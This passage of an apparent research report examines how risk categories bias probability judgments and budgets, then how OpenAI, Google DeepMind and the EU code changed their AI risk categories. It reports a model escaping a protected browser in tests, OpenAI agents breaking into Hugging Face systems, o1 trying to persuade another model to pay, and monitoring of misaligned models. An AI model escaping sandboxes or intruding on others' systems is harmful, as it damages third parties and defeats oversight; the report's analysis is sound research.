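Only about a sixth of the missing causes' share went to "other". The students with the short tree answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. Scaling up the full-tree answers for battery, fuel, engine and "other" to total 100% gives 43%, 32%, 12% and 13%, very close to the short-tree students' answers.

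A third group saw only the causes that the second group had not seen. They put 23% under "other" when they should have put 61%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. An incomplete list of AI risks might therefore draw attention away from the missing risks and make AI seem safer overall.

Slovic and colleagues' figures suggest that professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, did noticeably better than the students, although the paper describes them as almost as insensitive to the omissions. Mechanics with the short tree put 22% under "other" when the right figure was 44%. About 40% of the missing share therefore went there, compared with 16% for the students. But the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, and even on these figures the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing.

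Fischhoff and colleagues also split one branch of the tree into two, and people then judged the cause it described to be more important. Adding detail to the tree without changing its main branches had only small effects. If the same is true of risk taxonomies, listing fraud and cyberattacks under "misuse" would matter much less than giving each its own top-level category.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found a similar effect when people rated how much different goals mattered to a decision. The researchers always used three goals but described them with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave more weight to the goals described in more detail. Detail may have mattered more here than in the fault tree because each attribute received its own weight.

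### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

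support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Replacing a broad description with a list of its parts, called *unpacking*, usually increases the support people see for it. Suppose someone is estimating whether the next AI incident will be misuse or malfunction, and each word brings to mind 40 units of support. They would give misuse a probability of 40/80, or 50%. If the question instead mentions "fraud, hacking, harassment or any other misuse", support for misuse might rise to 60 and its probability to 60/100, or 60%, even though nothing about AI has changed. Unpacking malfunction as well would bring the figure back down.

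Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested whether splitting a category changes how likely doctors think it is. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half used a longer list that added three diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long list.

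Part of this could simply be memory, because the long list may have reminded doctors of appendicitis. A second test makes that explanation insufficient. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each for the probability of one outcome:

- dying in hospital (14% on average);
- leaving hospital but dying within a year (26%);
- living between one and ten years (55%);
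- living more than ten years (69%).

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, yet the average probabilities add up to 164%. Each group apparently gave too much weight to the outcome it was given and too little to those it had to imagine, even though possibilities such as a patient living for five years are obvious.

People don't simply overestimate the chance of whatever they are asked about, though. When one group of medical students estimated the chance that a patient would survive a hospital stay, and another group estimated the chance that the same patient would die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. Support theory predicts this, because neither description groups several alternatives under a vague "anything else".

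The theory also predicts a smaller effect when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. An AI company might therefore get better answers by asking "how many of the next 100 incidents?" than "how likely?". The improvement may be small, since the students with the car tree were already estimating frequencies and still showed the effect.

### From judgments to decisions

Redelmeier and colleagues also looked at a treatment decision. They told 148 medical students about a woman with a headache and a fever, whose lupus and steroid treatment made several serious causes possible. One version of the case mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, while the other also mentioned four conditions that were more worrying. Both versions included a statement that many diagnoses were possible. Of the students who read the first version, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32%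 of those who read the second.

This is the most relevant result for anyone writing a list of AI risks, because a longer list led people to act differently. But the result is fragile, because the gap amounts to about nine students. Redelmeier and colleagues report p < 0.05, but an ordinary two-sided test on those percentages gives p of about 0.09 if the two groups were equal in size.

The study also can't show which group made the better decision. The extra scans might have caught a dangerous infection or wasted money. A long list of AI risks could similarly lead a company to run more tests without finding more problems.

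### A budget of 120

People also tend to spread things evenly over whatever categories they are shown, which is called *partition dependence*. Ding and Feldman give an example in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. Someone who knows nothing about next week's forecast might give a 1 in 2 chance that Sunday will be the hottest day, because it either will or won't be. If asked which day will be hottest, the same person might give Sunday a 1 in 7 chance.

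*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) suggests that people start by giving each category equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. On this account, unlike in support theory, splitting a category could change people's answers even if it brought no new possibilities to mind. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe the same tendency when people divide money or choose between products.

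Suppose an official has 120 units of money to divide between misuse, malfunction and social harm. Someone then splits misuse into fraud, cyberattacks and harassment, without adding any new risks. If the official divides the money equally both times, the budgets are:

| | Three categories | Five categories |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40 | 72 (3 × 24) |
| Malfunction | 40 | 24 |
| Social harm | 40 | 24 |

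Few officials would follow the list so mechanically. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a probability judgment as a mixture of the evidence and an equal split, and a budget can be treated in the same way. If *w* is the weight on equal shares, then:

budget for misuse = (1 − *w*) × considered budget + *w* × equal-share budget

If the official thinks, after studying the evidence, that misuse deserves 40 units, and *w* is 0.25, misuse gets 40 units under the three-category list and 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 72 = 48 under the five-category list. The split adds 8 units instead of 32. With a *w* of 0.1, it adds only 3.2.

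The split can also bring the budget closer to what the official thinks is right. If the official thinks misuse deserves 60, the same 25% lean gives it 55 under three categories, which is 5 too low, and 63 under five, which is 3 too high. So it isn't safe to assume that the original list was neutral and the split introduced the bias. Three broad categories also push people towards giving each one a third.

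A benchmark can have the same problem even when no one's judgment is involved. AILuminate, the chatbot test from MLCommons, uses the same number of prompts for each of its 12 hazard categories, so nonviolent crimes make up a twelfth of the prompts. If MLCommons split that category into fraud, arson, drug offences and hacking, and wrote a full set of prompts for each, the share would rise to 4 out of 15, or 27%. A chatbot that was bad at refusing to help with these crimes would get a worse overall score, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

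Splitting a category can also draw attention away from it when people rank problems by size. Memory-safety flaws stood out at Microsoft because they made up most of the security flaws the company fixed. If Microsoft had counted them as a dozen separate types, they might not have looked like one problem with one solution. Someone who wants more money for a risk may do better to split it if a committee is dividing a budget, and to merge it if the committee will fund only the biggest item.

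### Security checklists

Software designers often look for threats with STRIDE, a checklist developed at Microsoft. Its six categories are spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). Studies of STRIDE are useful here because they measured how many threats people found, while participants in the fault-tree studies gave estimates.

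In 2015 Riccardo Scandariato and colleagues reported on 57 master's students who had used STRIDE to analyse a software design. The students found 1.8 genuine threats per hour. About 81% of the threats they reported were genuine, but they found only 36% of the threats in the researchers' reference list.

This study can't show whether the categories caused the students to miss threats, because every student used the same six. The students may have missed threats because they were inexperienced or short of time, or because the reference list was unusually thorough. To find out whether STRIDE helped or got in the way, the study would have needed one group with a different checklist and another with none.

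Katja Tuma and Scandariato's 2018 experiment compared two groups of students who both used STRIDE's categories. One group examined each part of the system separately, and the other examined pairs of parts that exchanged data. The first group found roughly 60% of the known threats and the second roughly 50%, and about 40% of the threats each group reported were wrong. How people work through a checklist seems to matter, even when its categories stay the same. An experiment on AI risk taxonomies would have to keep the procedure constant, or researchers could credit the categories for an improvement that came from the procedure.

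### Testing this on AI risks

The AI studies described earlier don't isolate the effect of a list on what people find. La Malfa and colleagues had 26 workers use three taxonomies, but the workers sorted scenarios that somebody else had written. In the 2024 Farsight study, people building AI applications became better at spotting harms on their own after using the tool. But Farsight also showed them news stories and AI-written examples of harm, so the improvement can't be attributed to its categories alone.

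A cleaner experiment would give testers the same chatbot and the same amount of time, and randomly assign each tester a list that either has a single category for misuse or splits misuse into three. Reviewers who didn't know which list a tester had used would then decide which of the reported problems were real.

The experiment should count the real problems testers find, both in total and in each category. If testers with the second list found more misuse and just as much of everything else, the split would have helped. If they found more misuse but that many fewer malfunctions, the split would only have shifted their attention. A third group could use a list that omits misuse, to test whether they overlook it as the students overlooked the ignition.

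### Do experts and committees escape?

Knowledge reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* repeated the test with missing branches and found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little. Fox and Clemen found less partition dependence among people with more knowledge, but still found some among leading experts in decision analysis. These experts presumably understood how probabilities work, so that understanding is evidently not enough to prevent the bias.

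Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that grouping also had a weaker effect on people with strong preferences about the options. This suggests that a category list will influence spending most where people know least and have no firm preferences. That probably describes unfamiliar AI risks better than fraud, for which banks have decades of loss figures.

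The replications had mixed results. Ding and Feldman repeated four studies from a 2003 paper with 603 Americans. They found partition dependence in most of the probability judgments, though the effect was usually weaker than in the original. Only one of the studies asked people to make a choice. In its original version, which offered a chance of a real reward, 23% of participants took the riskier option under one wording and 11% under another. The replication found no consistent support for partition dependence in that study, so a shift in someone's estimates may not carry over into their decisions.

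Results for consumer choices also conflict. In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments with 300 participants and found that dividing sweets between bowls in different ways had no clear effect on people's choices. But Ding and Feldman report that Feldman and another colleague later replicated the paper the task came from.

The effect has held up better when people divide money. In *Partition Dependence in Financial Aid Distribution to Income Categories*, Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) asked people at an American college how to divide financial aid between income groups. The answers depended clearly on where the researchers had drawn the income brackets, even though financial aid was a current issue at the college. The effect persisted in a second experiment, in which participants saw both sets of brackets and knew theirs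 had been assigned at random. Warning a committee that its categories are arbitrary may therefore not help much. But the participants weren't allocating real money, and nobody was going to challenge their figures.

Real budgets usually pass through a committee, which won't necessarily correct the bias. Averaging several people's answers cancels errors that point in different directions, but if ten members all lean 25% of the way towards equal shares, so will their average. Discussion could do more if someone raises a risk that isn't on the list or asks why fraud and cyberattacks are separate items. That is presumably more likely if the members didn't all prepare from the same list.

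An agency can also use two lists to measure its staff's lean toward equal shares. Suppose half the staff divide the 120 units over three categories and the other half over five, and misuse gets an average of 55 from the first half and 63 from the second. If the staff had relied entirely on equal shares, the gap would have been 32, so a gap of 8 implies a *w* of 8/32, or 0.25. Removing the lean from the first figure gives (55 − 0.25 × 40) / 0.75 = 60, the budget the staff would have chosen on the evidence alone. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) develops a more elaborate correction for experts' probabilities, which also allows for how their earlier answers influenced later ones.

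The method needs many people. If individual budgets for misuse typically differ from the average by about 20 units, a ten-person committee split in half would produce gaps of around 13 by chance, which would hide a real gap of 8. With 50 people in each half, chance gaps would shrink to about 4. The method also assumes that both halves hold similar views and are equally influenced by how their lists divide the risks. It can only correct for how a risk is divided, so a risk missing from both lists would still get almost nothing.

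## Have changes to AI risk categories changed what developers and governments do?

When AI developers change their risk categories, the test results they publish and the conditions they set for releasing a model tend to change too. It is much less clear whether their safeguards change. Developers often revise their categories while their priorities, their models and the law are also changing, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. For governments, the evidence shows which risks official documents mention, but not whether a list of risk categories influenced those documents.

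Three changes in 2025 come close to natural experiments, because researchers didn't control them but can compare what happened before and after. All three involve much the same risk, AI that manipulates people. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July, named harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September.

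### What a tracked category triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
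- the harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition;
- the harm would not have been possible with the tools of 2021;
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model rated "High" could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards even during development.

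OpenAI sets a warning level for each test in advance. One test for biological weapons has 322 questions about fixing virology experiments. Experts averaged 22% on it, and the warning level is 31%, roughly what an expert in the top fifth would score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 56%. On another test, Astra scored 63%, below the warning level of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a refusal can hide a model's ability, and this raised the score to 90%. Astra passed the warning level on three of the four tests for the High threshold, so OpenAI treats it as High.

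A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and advises whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Top management can overrule the group, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

None of this applies to risks that OpenAI doesn't track, which it leaves to other policies, such as rules about what customers may do with a product. "Research categories" fall between tracked and untracked risks. OpenAI studies them but has not given them thresholds.

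### The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

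OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by experts, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

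The rating was only one reason for these steps. Earlier that summer, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and links that pause to the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. A company with no cybersecurity category might well have paused after such an incident.

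After the break-in, OpenAI began monitoring all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. This extension did not apply to Sol, so it is the clearest effect of the rating rather than the break-in. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

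However, the framework left OpenAI a lot of discretion. For a Critical cybersecurity rating, it calls for OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not published a standard for these safeguards in advance, so outsiders had no fixed test for when work could resume. By 18 August, some training and evaluation of Astra was running under the new rules, while much of the other work was still paused.

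### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI promised to test for each and to state the level of risk before and after safeguards. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a model would have been rated Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

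Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower in every category. In the December 2024 system card for its o1 model, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as medium. In one of the tests, o1 tried to talk another AI model into making a payment.

In April 2025 OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet the criteria in its new framework, and argued that many persuasion risks need solutions from society as a whole. It moved these risks to its general rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion from the framework, though others praised the framework's clearer categories. The blogger thezvi found OpenAI's argument unconvincing because a risk that needs a response from society may also need one from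 the developer.

The most visible change since then is in what OpenAI publishes. Astra's system card rates the three categories that OpenAI still tracks (Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement) but not persuasion. However, the framework commits OpenAI to publishing its evaluations only for tracked categories, so persuasion would have disappeared from the system cards even if staff had kept running the same tests.

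There is no sign that removing the persuasion threshold changed a decision about a particular model. OpenAI had released o1 with a medium rating, so the model already met the condition that OpenAI dropped. The removal could matter more for a much more persuasive future model, because no persuasion threshold would block its release.

OpenAI also tests for some risks that it doesn't track. Astra's card includes results on emotional reliance, self-harm and the protection of users under 18, though these tests have no High or Critical threshold. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than Sol on all of them.

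In the same revision, OpenAI split "model autonomy" into three parts. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category but made long-range autonomy and autonomous replication (a model's ability to survive and copy itself) research categories. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list to the research list. In the budget experiments, people usually gave a category more money after it was split. Here, the split allowed OpenAI to keep thresholds for self-improvement and drop them for the other two parts. OpenAI explained that it did not yet understand well enough how those two parts could lead to severe harm.

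### Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model without safeguards could pose a risk of severe harm. A company representative told Axios that it had developed a new set of tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

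In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described a method for testing whether AI models manipulate people. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets material that doesn't involve AI, another interacts with a model that has no explicit instruction to steer them, and the third interacts with a model that does. The researchers then measure attitudes again and observe how participants behave. This tests manipulation much more directly than having one AI model try to persuade another.

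The company might have developed these tests even without the new category, though. Its researchers published tests of persuasion and deception on human participants in March 2024, a year and a half before the category existed. The company may have added the category because it was already worried about manipulation and knew how to measure it.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, requires a closer assessment and a response plan when a model approaches the manipulation level. Before releasing a model that reaches this level, the company must judge that its safeguards have made the risk acceptably low. It must also protect the model against theft or decide that its existing security is adequate.

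The April version also introduced lower thresholds for CBRN weapons and for a model's ability to evade human control, but not for manipulation. These thresholds are for "significant" rather than "severe" harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes them but criticises the framework for not explaining how significant CBRN harm differs from severe CBRN harm. Without that explanation, two assessors could easily disagree about which threshold a model had reached.

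### The EU's four systemic risks

Developers sign the EU code voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. These duties are separate from the Act's risk tiers for AI systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with the code and with California's SB 53. It covers all four systemic risks, including manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from another of its lists 13 months earlier.

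| Systemic risk | Closest categories in the Preparedness Framework | Levels in the new document |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity | Three; the top two closely match High and Critical |
| CBRN weapons | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological (research only) | Three; the top two closely match High and Critical for biology and chemistry |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement; several research categories | Three, mostly exploratory |
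| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be for the first three risks. For manipulation, it describes its approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It had made a similar argument in 2025, when it described persuasion as a problem for systems and society. The code therefore led OpenAI to include manipulation in its compliance document, but without thresholds like those for the other three risks.

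The levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons repeat much of the Preparedness Framework's wording, and OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new headings seem to have changed little about how the company assesses these risks.

The definition of severe harm changed more. The new document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The threshold in the Preparedness Framework is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An influence campaign that falls short of the older threshold could meet the newer one, so the lower threshold may do more to bring manipulation into scope than giving it a heading.

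The code has most clearly affected reporting. OpenAI must now decide at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, and must assess the new framework every year. According to the GovAI review, Anthropic published a separate document covering its legal duties, while Google DeepMind did not.

### Safeguards that serve several risks

Redrawing categories may matter little if the same safeguards apply either way. OpenAI requires the same standard of security controls for a High rating in any of its three tracked categories, so a model already rated High in biology faces no further security requirement if it is also rated High in self-improvement. The monitoring that OpenAI extended because of Astra's cybersecurity rating also checks for data theft and destructive behaviour, and it can interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity.

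A rating for one risk can also trigger safeguards against another. In the Preparedness Framework's list of thresholds, cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised the concern that if OpenAI set the cybersecurity threshold too high, these safeguards would also arrive late.

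Google DeepMind merged misalignment with AI research and development in its April 2026 framework. The GovAI review suggests that the company did so because the two risks arise in similar ways and need similar safeguards.

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. They grouped them by what an organisation would do:

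| Kind of mitigation | Examples | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | Testing, data governance, monitoring after release | 295 | 36% |
| Governance and oversight | Risk management, board oversight, whistleblower protection | 248 | 30% |
| Transparency and accountability | Incident reports, access for outside researchers | 171 | 21% |
| Technical and security | Protecting models from theft, filtering content | 101 | 12% |
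| Unclassified | "Safety culture" | 16 | 2% |

Many of these mitigations could help with almost any risk. For example, an employee protected by a whistleblower policy can report a security flaw or a biased hiring tool. Saeri and colleagues tried grouping the mitigations by the risk each one addresses, but found that they could fit more of them by combining other principles.

That is only weak evidence that most mitigations are shared, because Saeri and colleagues did not count how many serve several risks. Seven of the 13 documents, which supply 539 of the 831 mitigations, explicitly link mitigations to risks. Four documents make no such links, but a mitigation listed without a risk may still be meant for a specific one. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), argues that an organisation worried about misinformation would probably need different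 measures from one worried about dangerous capabilities.

If a company stops tracking a risk, the number of safeguards it could drop depends on how many also work against its other tracked risks. Suppose a company tracks three risks and has 100 safeguards, of which 70 work against all three risks and 10 work against each risk alone. If it stopped tracking one risk, it could drop at most 10 safeguards, because the other two risks would still require the shared ones. If only 10 safeguards were shared and the other 90 were split equally among the risks, it could drop up to 30.

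Tests are harder to reuse across risk categories than safeguards are. For example, asking a model questions about virology doesn't test whether it can manipulate voters. Even a shared safeguard may need tuning for each risk, since a monitor built to spot hacking could easily miss an influence campaign. Removing a category is therefore likely to affect testing more than general security, which fits what has happened with persuasion so far.

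### What government documents cover

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has mapped about 1,000 AI governance documents to the subdomains of its risk taxonomy. The documents come from AGORA, a collection maintained by CSET, the Georgetown research centre. A language model rated how well each document covers each subdomain.

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
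| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
| Compromise of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Most of these gaps also appeared in the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed or in the taxonomy built from Reddit posts.

"Governance failure" may rank too high, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the language model tended to label a document as covering a risk whenever it contained language about governance. Documents about AI governance contain a lot of such language. In the mitigation review, the initiative had people check every label that a language model suggested.

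The collection consists mostly of US government proposals, so the ranking doesn't describe the law in force, either in the US or worldwide. Other rules may also apply to a risk that AI proposals leave out. For example, energy and pollution laws can apply to data centres without mentioning AI. Similarly, OpenAI's rules on political campaigning apply to persuasion even though it isn't a tracked category.

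The mapping can't show whether published lists of risks influenced lawmakers. Privacy, for example, has a long legal history, so governments would probably have written about it without any AI taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is and whether it fits existing legal concepts. To find evidence of influence, researchers would need to compare similar documents from before and after a list appeared, and use lawmakers who had not used the list as a comparison group.

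### Did the categories cause the changes?

Each change that followed a new category or rating has at least one other plausible explanation:

| Event | Clearest difference afterwards | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | No persuasion rating in Astra's system card | OpenAI may already have considered testing before release a poor way to handle persuasion |
| Google DeepMind adds manipulation | New tests with human participants | Its researchers were already testing persuasion, and the EU code had just named the same risk |
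| The EU code names four risks | OpenAI publishes a document covering all four | California's SB 53 also required a published framework |
| OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | The Hugging Face break-in had already made OpenAI more cautious |

Comparing the two companies does not solve this problem, even though OpenAI dropped manipulation from its categories in the same year that Google DeepMind added it. Google DeepMind then described new tests on people, while OpenAI was still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. The change in categories could have caused this difference, but it could also be that Google DeepMind's managers thought such tests were more useful than OpenAI's managers did, and each company chose its categories to match.

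*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, shortly before the Astra rating. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, staffing changes could partly explain differences between Astra's system card and earlier ones.

The evidence is strongest for Astra, because OpenAI wrote down what a Critical rating would require long before any model received one. In 2025, the company could have chosen categories that suited its plans, but it is unlikely to have known how those categories would restrict a model in 2026. However, OpenAI's own staff ran most of the tests, and its managers decided when the safeguards were good enough.
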